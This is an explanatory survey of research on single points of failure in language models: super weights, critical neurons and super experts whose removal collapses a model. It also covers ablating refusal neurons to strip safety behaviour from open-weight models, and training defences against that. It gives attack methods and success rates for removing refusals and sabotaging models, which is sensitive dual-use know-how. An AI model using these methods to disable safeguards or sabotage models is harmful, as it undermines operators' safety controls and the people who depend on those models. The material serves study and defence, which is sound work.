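# Single points of failure inside neural networks as off switches and as targets for sabotage

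## Weights, neurons, features and what it means for a model to fail

A single point of failure is a part whose loss alone stops a whole system from working. Some neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, have such parts. A language model may hold billions of learned numbers, called weights, and removing just one usually has no noticeable effect. A few matter far more, and the extreme case is the super weight, a single number whose removal ruins the model's output. Researchers at Apple found super weights in several openly available models. Other small parts support only one behaviour, and the rest of the model keeps working without them.

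These parts matter to people who worry about losing control of a powerful model and want a quick and certain way to disable it. They also matter to people who depend on a model and want to be sure that no outsider can disable it. Whether one weak point could serve as both an off switch and a target for sabotage depends on how the network computes, what counts as failure, and who can change the network.

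### How a layer computes

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its output. They normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input. A neuron is one unit of a layer and produces one activation.

Suppose a neuron receives three activations, 2, 0 and −1, and its weights for them are 0.5, 4 and −1. The products are 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, this neuron's activation is 2. The largest weight, 4, made no difference because it multiplied an activation of zero, so a weight's importance depends on the activations it multiplies as well as on its size.

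Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each position in the list is a channel. As a token passes through the network, every layer adds its output to the list, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey research on the internals of models and write out the steps. If h is the stream entering a layer, then:

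h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the job of each, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), is to retrieve relevant information from the residual streams. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each token separately:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

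Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is the nonlinear function. Multiplying by W₁ usually makes the list much longer, and multiplying by W₂ returns it to its original length. A layer's width is the number of neurons or channels in it.

Each layer adds to the stream, so a very large number from an early layer stays in the total and enters the calculations of every later layer unless something cancels it. Deleting a part removes its contribution and also changes the inputs to all later layers. Those layers may make the error worse or partly compensate for it, and the equations alone are not enough to predict which.

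### Neurons and features

Papers differ on which units they count as neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can mean a single dimension of any activation, but covers only the units in the middle of the MLP, between the two multiplications. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) also counts each row or column of the weight tables in attention as a neuron. "One neuron in a thousand" can therefore mean different things in different papers. Deleting one neuron disables all the weights that lead into and out of it, which number in the thousands in a large model.

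A feature is a pattern of activations that represents something, such as the colour blue or praise. Single neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers often look for features as directions, meaning fixed proportions across many neurons or channels. If a feature's direction across two channels is 0.6 and 0.8, and the channels' activations are 5 and 10, the feature's strength is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11.

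One explanation for the shared neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory, which mainly concerns how wide a layer must be for a decoder to recover the features despite interference between them. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains unproven in large language models, and that neurons can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

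Whether a network has a single point of failure can depend on whether one examines its weights, neurons or features. A feature spread over a thousand neurons may survive the loss of any one of them and still vanish when someone removes its direction. The feature would then be a single point of failure even though no single neuron is. But finding a direction that controls a behaviour does not show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, the trained tendency to decline harmful requests, which a model may represent in several layers and components at once.

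### Measuring the damage

Researchers use ablation to see what depends on a part. They remove the part, usually by setting it to zero, and compare the model before and after. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that zero is an arbitrary choice because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for that part. Some researchers instead substitute the part's average activation or its activation on a different input.

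The choice of replacement values can greatly change how much the ablated neurons seem to matter. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers ablated the 0.1 percent of neurons that contributed most to language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and change). Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points when the replacement values came from contrasting inputs (the counterfactual method), but by only 6.2 points when they were averages. With both methods, accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than one point, which suggests that these neurons mainly serve language tasks.

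Setting part of a model to an abnormal value may do harm that has little to do with that part's normal role, which is a problem for anyone trying to explain the model. This matters less for shutdown or sabotage, where it is enough that a zero in one place wrecks the model, whatever the part was for.

Perplexity is the usual measure of overall damage. It shows how badly a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the calculation uses the probabilities p₁ to p_N that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

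perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. The best possible score is 1. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 scores 100,000, and one that gives high probability to wrong tokens can score even worse. Perplexities are comparable only for the same vocabulary and the same text. A model and its damaged copy share a vocabulary and can be tested on the same text, so their scores can be compared.

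Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25 percent, so a model whose score falls from 70 percent to 25 is doing no better than guessing. Such a fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the knowledge being tested. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablated one attention head in small Llama models and saw scores on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge drop to about the guessing level, while scores on other general tests changed little. They suspect that the head handled the multiple-choice format, in which case the models still had much of the knowledge.

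### Collapse and the loss of one behaviour

The same experiments produced two different kinds of failure. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, ablating a single head caused a general collapse in ability. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 81 points and the average on four general benchmarks fell by 38. The model often repeated a sentence from its own reasoning, or returned the same piece of code whatever the question. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating five chosen heads removed one skill and left most of the others intact. The score on a set of mathematics problems fell by about 60 points, while the general average fell by about one.

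When Bair and colleagues kept the heads for a task and ablated most of the others, the model performed poorly, so those five heads did not contain the skill. A part can be necessary for a behaviour even when most of the computation happens elsewhere, just as a fuse is necessary for a lamp.

Collapse is obvious from a model's first few answers, but the loss of one behaviour can go unnoticed. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may have much the same perplexity and benchmark scores as before, so its operator would have to test refusal directly to detect the change.

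NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly separates availability breakdowns, in which an attacker stops people from using a system, from integrity violations, in which an attacker makes the system produce wrong outputs. A NIST presentation by Vassilev adds misuse, in which someone deliberately evades the restrictions an owner has placed on a generative model. Removing a model's refusals fits best under misuse, because its outputs may still be accurate.

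### Random faults and chosen ones

A worn memory chip alters a number at random, while an attacker chooses which number to alter. NIST's classification of attacks excludes accidental flaws. How much the attacker's choice matters depends on how evenly a network spreads its work across its neurons, as a toy example with ten neurons shows.

Suppose two networks each output the sum of ten neurons' contributions, where a contribution is the neuron's activation multiplied by a weight. On some input, every activation is 1 and the output is 1 in both networks. In the first network, each neuron contributes 0.1. In the second, one neuron contributes 0.9 and the other nine together contribute 0.1.

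| Event | Output, ten equal neurons | Output, one dominant neuron |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One of the less important neurons fails | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The most important neuron fails | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One neuron fails at random (average) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last row shows, surprisingly, that the average damage is the same in both networks if every neuron is equally likely to fail. The first network always loses 10 percent, while the second loses about 1 percent in nine cases out of ten and 90 percent in the other. A test that deleted random neurons and reported only the average would make the two networks look equally robust, and a short test of the second would probably miss the dominant neuron.

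Suppose each network gives the right answer as long as its output stays above 0.5. The first network survives the loss of any four neurons. It has redundancy, meaning that several parts can do the same job, so losing one does little harm. The second survives the loss of all nine minor neurons, which leaves 0.9, but fails as soon as it loses the dominant one. It therefore withstands random faults fairly well but has almost no defence against an attacker who knows which neuron to target.

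In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) analysed networks of this general form and derived a limit on how many neurons a network can lose, which shrinks as its largest weight grows. In their worst case, an adversary silences the neurons with the largest weights while the network processes an input that activates them strongly. Silencing even a dominant neuron changes nothing on an input that leaves it at zero, so losing a part can disable a model on every input only if the model uses that part on every input.

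El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also distinguish neurons that stop sending values from neurons that send arbitrary ones. Redundancy helps much less against arbitrary values. If one neuron in the first toy network sends −10 instead of 1, its contribution becomes −1 and the output falls to −0.1, even though the other nine work normally. They proved that no network can tolerate even one such neuron unless the values it can send are bounded.

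### Who can change a model

Four kinds of people might make such a change, and their access differs widely. A user who only types prompts is not one of them, because prompts change the model's activations but not its weights.

The operator runs the model and controls the stored weights. Operators can already stop a model by shutting down their servers, so a weak point in the network is less useful to them than it might seem. It would let them disable the model by changing very little data, and restore it by writing the old value back. It might also let them switch off one behaviour and keep the rest working.

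Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read and change every number in it, with unlimited time to experiment, but only in their own copy. A safety behaviour that depends on a small part of the model is a target because they need to change so little. The damage can spread if they republish the altered copy, because organisations increasingly build on models that others have trained, as NIST points out.

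A person who shares the hardware, such as another customer of the same cloud provider, normally has no permission to access the model. But they may be able to disturb the memory and cause a bit flip, which changes one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This gives them very little control, so they need a place where a tiny change does great harm. NIST treats attacks on the machines that host a model as ordinary cybersecurity, so its classification of attacks on machine learning does not cover this kind of access.

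Someone who supplies training data influences a model's weights without having direct access to them. They cannot directly attack an existing weak point, but they may be able to create one in the form of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

Silencing a dominant neuron has the same effect no matter who does it, so a neuron that serves as the operator's off switch can also be a target for sabotage. A saboteur may need to succeed only once, on one copy, but an off switch has to work on whichever version is running when the operator needs it. The operator can also use it only on copies they can still change. Anyone else who has an intact copy of the weights can restore the missing value.

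## Single weights and neurons whose removal breaks a language model

The clearest example of a single point of failure is one weight in Llama-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. When Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set this weight to zero and left the billions of others unchanged, the model began to produce gibberish. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 percent. Most of the tests are multiple choice, so guessing would average about 29 percent. On the one test without answer options, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 0.5 percent.

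For comparison, the researchers kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, which did very little harm. They also removed the super weight but restored the very large activation it normally produces, which recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
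| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. Versions trained to follow instructions had super weights in the same positions as the original models. A saboteur who finds a super weight in a popular open-weight model has therefore probably also found it in many models that other people have built from that model.

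Without its super weight, Llama-7B strongly favoured common words and punctuation. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, and that of a comma rose about tenfold. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81 percent probability. The damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9 percent.

### From one weight to a massive activation

A super weight matters because of the activation it multiplies. An MLP's output in one channel is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, usually thousands of small terms that partly cancel. If one neuron has an activation of 200 and a weight of 3, and the other terms add up to 1, the output is 601. Setting that one weight to zero reduces the output to 1. Many of the 7,000 other large weights may multiply activations near zero, which would explain why removing them had so little effect.

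A super weight produces a massive activation, which is far larger than its neighbours and appears in the same channel for most inputs. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B shrank this activation by 75 percent, so that one weight produces most of it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer instead of building up gradually.

The residual stream then carries the massive activation forward. If each later layer adds around 5 or −5, a value of 601 hardly changes. Yu and colleagues saw the same value in the same channel across successive layers, regardless of the prompt. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which mainly studied Llama and Qwen models, massive activations are present only in the intermediate layers, so these models must remove them before producing an output.

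Massive activations affect attention through normalisation, a step that rescales a token's list of numbers before a layer uses it. A common method divides each number by the root mean square of the whole list:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

In a list of 4,096 channels where one activation is 600 and the others are about 1 or −1, the root mean square is about 9.4. Dividing by it leaves the massive activation at about 64 but shrinks the others to about 0.1 or −0.1. Nearly everything that distinguished this token from other tokens was in those smaller values, so the next layer receives almost the same list whatever the text was. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* identifies these near-constant lists as the link between massive activations and attention sinks.

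An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little useful information. It is usually the first token in the text. An attention head gives each token a score s and converts the scores into shares:

share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

A head's attention shares always add up to 100 percent, even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. A sink gives the head somewhere to put its attention without changing the result much. If the massive activation disappears, the heads may spread that attention over ordinary tokens and add irrelevant information to the stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts that when earlier researchers gave models an explicit learned bias in attention that could serve the same purpose, massive activations did not form.

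This chain explains only part of the damage. Restoring the massive activation in Llama-7B recovered less than half of the lost accuracy and left perplexity at 721. Removing the super weight also causes smaller changes in the same channel for every other token, and restoring one large activation does not repair them.

Researchers also disagree about how closely massive activations and attention sinks depend on each other. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), the massive activation appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. This order would be expected if massive activations cause sinks. The two usually occur together in standard models, but *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes a change to training that greatly reduced massive activations while the sinks remained,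 so a model can evidently have a sink without a massive activation. The paper proposes that models learn massive activations because these activations dampen the strong training signals that sinks create.

### Small sets of neurons

Removing a whole neuron is cruder than removing one weight, and researchers have tried it on more models. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tested 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. In every model, it found a small set of neurons whose removal raised perplexity at least tenfold. In the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, the set contained three neurons out of 1.1 billion, by the paper's count.

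The table lists the models by the number of neurons removed. Those marked R1 are Qwen and Llama models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| R1 Qwen-7B | 3 | 34.6 | 5,590 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
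| R1 Llama-8B | 3 | 17.6 | 281,000 |
| R1 Llama-70B | 3 | 7.9 | 22,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 13.4 | 379,000 |
| R1 Qwen-14B | 4 | 12.9 | 6,850 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 7.7 | 2,390 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 11.2 | 3,340 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Gemma-2B | 9 | 12.6 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
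| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 9.8 | 96,400 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.2 | 95,100 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 13 | 8.5 | 2.7 million |
| R1 Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.1 | 1,280 |
| R1 Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.4 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

The perplexity increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude reported in the paper's abstract occurred in Gemma-7B, not in the 72B model whose collapse is described in the same sentence. The 72B model's perplexity rose about two-thousandfold, which is still enough to make its output useless.

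The models differed greatly in how badly they failed. Removing 45 neurons from Qwen2.5-32B raised its perplexity only about fourteenfold. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise, their method removed more than 1,000 neurons from that model without reaching the threshold, while removing the same three neurons was still enough in Gemma-7B. The counts are upper limits on how many neurons must be removed, because the researchers removed neurons in a fixed order and did not try every combination.

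In most cases the collapse was sudden. Qin and colleagues asked R1 Llama-70B for the capital of France and removed its three critical neurons one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 74 percent with one neuron removed and 46 percent with two, which still made it the most likely answer. Removing the third reduced the probability to 0.0005 percent, and more than 30,000 other tokens became more likely than "Paris".

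They then removed every possible combination of the four critical neurons in two small models. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity was 17.9 at the start, at most 18.5 with one neuron gone, at most 24.9 with three gone, and 1.6 million with all four gone. Results for Llama-3.2-3B were similar. Any one of the four neurons is apparently enough to keep the model running, so none of them is a single point of failure. An operator or a saboteur would have to disable all four, and a test that removed neurons one at a time would not reveal that the set is critical.

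The failure affects every task. After losing their critical neurons, three models of about 70 billion weights scored zero on seven benchmarks, including multiple-choice tests on which guessing should earn some points. They scored zero because they wrote repeated backslashes or jumbled characters instead of answers in the required form. The scores therefore do not measure how much of the models' stored knowledge survived.

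Further training did not change which neurons were critical. Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B, and removing the same neurons from two earlier Llama models of the same size disabled those models too, raising their perplexity from about 4 to more than 20 million. These neurons are in the same kind of component as super weights, so the two studies may well have found the same mechanism at different scales.

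Models that process images can have the same weakness. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) removed neurons from two models that answer questions about pictures. Removing four neurons from the language part of LLaVA-1.5-7b was enough to stop it from producing meaningful text. Removing neurons from the vision parts only made the model worse at understanding images.

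The second model, InstructBLIP, required the removal of between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object in the picture. But Lu and colleagues ranked its neurons by a different measure and removed them a hundred at a time. InstructBLIP's language model is also derived from the original Llama-7B, which has a super weight, so a much smaller critical set probably exists.

### Super experts

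Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. This could make a model more robust, since no expert handles everything.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few experts were indispensable. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and removing three of them made the model repeat itself until it reached its length limit. They identified ten such super experts among more than 15,000 in DeepSeek-R1, and one among 256 in Mistral's Mixtral.

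Removing DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts cut its score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 from 97.6 percent to 4 percent, and its score on questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 79 percent to zero. Removing ten random experts made almost no difference. Removing the super experts raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, which on its own would suggest a mild loss of quality. The damage was probably much worse on the benchmarks because the model has to continue from its own mistakes when it writes a long solution, whereas a perplexity test supplies the correct text at every step.

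Short multiple-choice tests also understate the harm. With its step-by-step reasoning turned off, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 70 percent on nine benchmarks before the removal and 55 percent after. With reasoning turned on, its average on a harder set of tests fell from 69 percent to 4 percent. The first set of results alone would suggest that the model was merely impaired, when it could solve almost no problems that needed several steps.

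The mechanism resembles the one in Llama-7B. The router sends the first token of a text to the super experts, whose outputs create a massive activation, and later layers use that token as an attention sink. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the massive activation builds up over three layers. Removing all three of the model's super experts eliminated its massive activations and cut the share of attention going to the sink by around 90 percent across its layers.

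A super expert is still much larger than a super weight. The three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B together contain about 14 million weights, or about 0.05 percent of the model. The difference in size matters mainly to an attacker who can change only a few weights.

### Do all language models have super weights?

Two later studies question how general super weights are. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post from the company Ceramic.ai, looked for them in four mixture-of-experts models. All four had unusually large activations that pointed to possible super weights. Setting those weights to zero made Qwen3 incoherent, but the other three models continued to write normally. Qwen3's candidate weights were inside the same three super experts that Su and colleagues had found.

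Wesel suggests that mixture-of-experts training discourages super weights because it penalises a router that relies too heavily on a few experts. Qwen3's training applies this penalty more loosely, over a larger batch of text, which may let some experts become indispensable. The study did not test this by comparing models trained with and without the looser penalty.

The title overstates the experiment's result. In the three models that survived, the large activations remained after Wesel removed the suspected weights, so those weights may not be their source. The benchmark of 570 multiple-choice questions was also a weak test of damage, because Qwen3 scored above chance on it while producing nonsense in conversation. Su and colleagues had already shown that other mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-R1, fail when they lose a few experts, so such models may depend on a very small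 part even if no single weight is critical.

In the second study, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Amazon researchers Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed weights from ten models, and five collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13 to almost 48,000 in OLMo-1B, a small open model, and became too large to compute in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The other five models were unaffected, and the researchers conclude that super weights are not universal.

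However, the researchers chose the weights differently in the two groups. In the five models that collapsed, they removed super weights that Yu and colleagues had already identified by their effect on activations. In the other five, they removed two of the largest weights. Yu and colleagues had shown in 2024 that removing large weights is usually harmless, so the lack of collapse in the second group is unsurprising and cannot show that those models have no super weights. Qin and colleagues found critical sets of 4, 4 and 11 neurons in versions of three of those five models.

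Yu and colleagues identified super weights from a single input, so other inputs might have pointed to other weights. Subramanian and colleagues at Amazon strengthened the finding when they ran 1,000 passages of text through OLMo-1B and the same nine weights produced the largest activations every time. A reliable off switch would need this consistency.

Researchers also tested whether training only the most important weights would improve a model efficiently, but it made the models much worse. OLMo-1B answered 61 percent of a set of science questions correctly before this training and about 25 percent afterwards, which is no better than guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights raised the score to 64 percent.

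They argue that a super weight works together with the rest of its layer, so changing it alone disrupts how they work together. But they trained groups of 100 to 8,192 weights, while Yu and colleagues found only a handful of super weights in any model, so the experiment is better evidence about large weights in general than about super weights. The comparison with random weights also rests on a single training run.

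Together, these studies make it likely that many language models can be broken by removing a very small part, though not always a single weight. None of the studies covers models released after 2025 or the leading closed models, whose weights outside researchers cannot inspect.

### Features that only seem important

Massive activations also complicate the search for single points of failure among features. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of directions and rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. They then ablate one feature at a time and treat the features whose removal does the most damage as the most important.

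In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders several times on each of ten language models, from different random starting points. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, although an important feature should appear in every run. Of 50 features picked at random, only 19 to 27 would have had no match.

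This happens because massive activations make a model's activations vary mainly along one direction, which accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of all the variation. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild this direction from many different combinations of features. For example, if the dominant direction has a strength of 100, one feature might supply 50 of it along with an unwanted 30 in some other direction, and a second might supply the other 50 along with −30 in that same direction, so the unwanted parts cancel. Ablating the first feature leaves the second one's −30 uncancelled, and that error can damage the model's predictions.

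In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the unwanted part of each top feature and kept its share of the dominant direction. This reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage. The features seemed vital mainly because of how the autoencoder divided the activations, and another training run would have divided them differently.

Features of this kind made up about 1 percent of each dictionary but accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation importance. The multiples were lowest in the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction was weakest, and the most important features in those models did recur between runs.

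The usual measure of an autoencoder's quality hides the problem. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variation, and the autoencoder reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then:

unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder left only 0.04 percent of the total variation unexplained, but it left 33 percent of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained. Most of the information about the text should be outside that direction.

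Delisle and Tan's correction subtracts the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adds it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred between runs from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Anyone who claims that a behaviour depends on one feature should therefore check that the feature reappears in a second autoencoder.

### Reducing massive activations by design

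If heads use attention sinks because they have no other way to do nothing, giving them one should make the sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did this by adding a gate to each attention head. Most of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token:

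gated output = head output × σ(xW)

Here x is the token's list of activations, W is a table of learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A head can close its gate and output almost nothing when its output wouldn't be useful. The gates were nearly closed most of the time, averaging 0.12.

Qiu and colleagues trained several versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights. The table gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over the layers, and the share of attention that went to the first token.

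| Version | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Gate on each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| Same gate, but never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.90 |
| Gate that ignores the current token | 471 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Gate on the information before heads combine it | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |

A gate whose value could not fall below 0.5 left the massive activations and the attention sink almost intact, which supports the idea that attention heads need a way to produce no output. The last version reduced the largest activations by nearly 90 percent, but almost a third of all attention still went to the first token. This agrees with the finding in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that sinks can exist without massive activations.

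The best gated model also predicted text better than the model without gates, and gating slowed training by less than 2 percent. Developers therefore have reasons besides security to adopt it. Smaller activations make a model less sensitive to rounding errors, and they may also limit how much an error from a flipped bit can grow.

Gating weakens the main known way that a super weight affects the rest of a model, but a gated model could still depend heavily on a few weights in some other way. Qiu and colleagues measured activations, attention and performance. The direct test would be to remove individual weights and neurons from their gated and ungated models and compare the damage.

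## Small parts of a model that carry refusal or harmful output

Removing a super weight ruins everything a language model does, but other small parts support a single behaviour, such as refusal. Work in 2024 traced the refusal of harmful requests largely to one direction in a model's activations or to a small share of its neurons, and later work traced it to even smaller parts. People who can edit an open-weight model can now remove most of its refusals while leaving its other abilities mostly intact.

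Ordinary safety training does little to keep a model refusing harmful requests once its main refusal neurons are disabled. It rewards refusal only while all the neurons are working, so nothing in the training makes refusal withstand the loss of some of them. In *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 14 of 313 harmful requests when intact, and more ordinary safety training reduced that to zero. With the main refusal neurons disabled, the model answered 279 requests without the extra training and 245 with it.

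Two defences from July and August 2026 try to remove this dependence by training a model to refuse while its main refusal neurons are switched off.

### Training a model to refuse without its main refusal neurons

Xie and colleagues call their method Distributed Safety Alignment. They estimate how much each MLP neuron supports refusal, select the 8,000 that matter most, and train the model further with those neurons held at zero throughout. They also apply dropout to the remaining neurons, setting a random 15 percent to zero for each token and scaling up the others to compensate.

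Under these conditions, the model trains on harmful requests paired with refusals and on ordinary requests paired with normal answers. Training tries to minimise:

total loss = refusal loss + 0.5 × ordinary-answer loss

Each loss is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. The researchers remove the masks after training, so the finished model uses all its neurons and runs at its usual speed. Training took about 15 minutes in their test.

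The mask forces the model to learn refusal somewhere else, and dropout discourages it from settling in another small group of neurons. To see why, suppose that a model refuses when a total is high enough, and that each neuron j contributes cⱼ to the total. Dropout at rate p leaves the average total unchanged but makes it vary:

variance = p / (1 − p) × (c₁² + … + cₙ²)

If one neuron contributes 10 and the rest contribute nothing, the sum of squares is 100 and the variance at a 15 percent rate is about 17.6. If 100 neurons contribute 0.1 each, the total is still 10, but the sum of squares is 1 and the variance is about 0.18. Training penalises the model whenever the total falls too low, so it favours spreading the contribution across many neurons.

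The same sum of squares limits the damage an attacker can do. Removing any K neurons lowers the total by at most:

√(K × (c₁² + … + cₙ²))

For 25 neurons in the second arrangement, this comes to 5, so at least half of the total survives. In the first arrangement, removing one neuron leaves nothing. Xie and colleagues offer this as an approximate explanation, not a guarantee, because removing neurons from a real network changes the contributions of those that remain.

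Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, use masks more sparingly. Each training step pairs a harmful request with a harmless one. On the harmful request, they hold the main refusal neurons at zero for the first 50 tokens of the response and train the model to refuse anyway. On the harmless request, all the neurons work, and the model learns to give the same answer as a frozen copy of the original:

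total loss = 5 × refusal loss + 0.5 × difference from the original

They calculate the difference by comparing the probabilities the two models give each possible next token. If p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the retrained model's, they add up p × log(p / q) over all tokens. Suppose the original gives two tokens 80 and 20 percent. The difference is zero if the retrained model does the same, and about 0.19 if it gives them 50 percent each.

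The comparison with the original stops the model from refusing everything. When Ying and colleagues left it out, the attack hardly ever succeeded, but replies to between 27 and 73 of 100 school mathematics problems contained typical refusal phrases, compared with none when they included it. The method needed only 600 pairs of requests, and most training runs took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

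### How the defended models held up

Both studies used the same 313 harmful requests. They attacked each defended model by finding and removing the neurons it now relied on for refusal, instead of reusing the list from training. The table shows how many requests each model answered after this attack, for the nine models of similar type that both studies tested.

| Model | Distributed Safety Alignment: before | After | Mask2Shield: before | After |
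|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 30 | 253 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 10 | 260 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 9 | 279 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 18 | 270 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 210 | 37 | 265 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 7 | 236 | 7 |
| Llama 3 or 3.1 8B | 221 | 7 | 261 | 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 62 | 11 | 210 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 3 | 273 | 1 |

The results do not show which defence is better. The two attacks had the same design, yet the original Gemma-7B answered 62 requests in one study and 210 in the other, so the tests must have differed in a way the papers do not explain.

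More persistent attacks made limited progress. Xie and colleagues attacked their defended Qwen2.5-7B in three rounds, looking each time for the neurons that had taken over refusal. By the end, they had removed almost three times as many neurons as in the standard attack, and the model answered 39 requests, up from 9. In another test, weakening refusal by a set amount took about 44 times as many neurons in the defended model as in the original.

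Ying and colleagues tried a second attack, which also works in rounds but selects neurons by a different rule. On one common set of harmful requests, it succeeded about 96 percent of the time against four undefended models and at most 6 percent of the time against versions trained with Mask2Shield.

Ying and colleagues also removed more and more of the neurons linked to refusal from a defended Llama-3.2-1B. The model never answered more than 18 of the 313 requests. With 5 percent of its MLP neurons removed, about a third of its responses were no longer usable text, and with 10 percent removed, none were usable. An attacker seeking harmful answers this way would therefore wreck the model before getting many of them. The same method would serve a saboteur who only wanted to wreck the model, but the study deliberately excluded that kind of attack.

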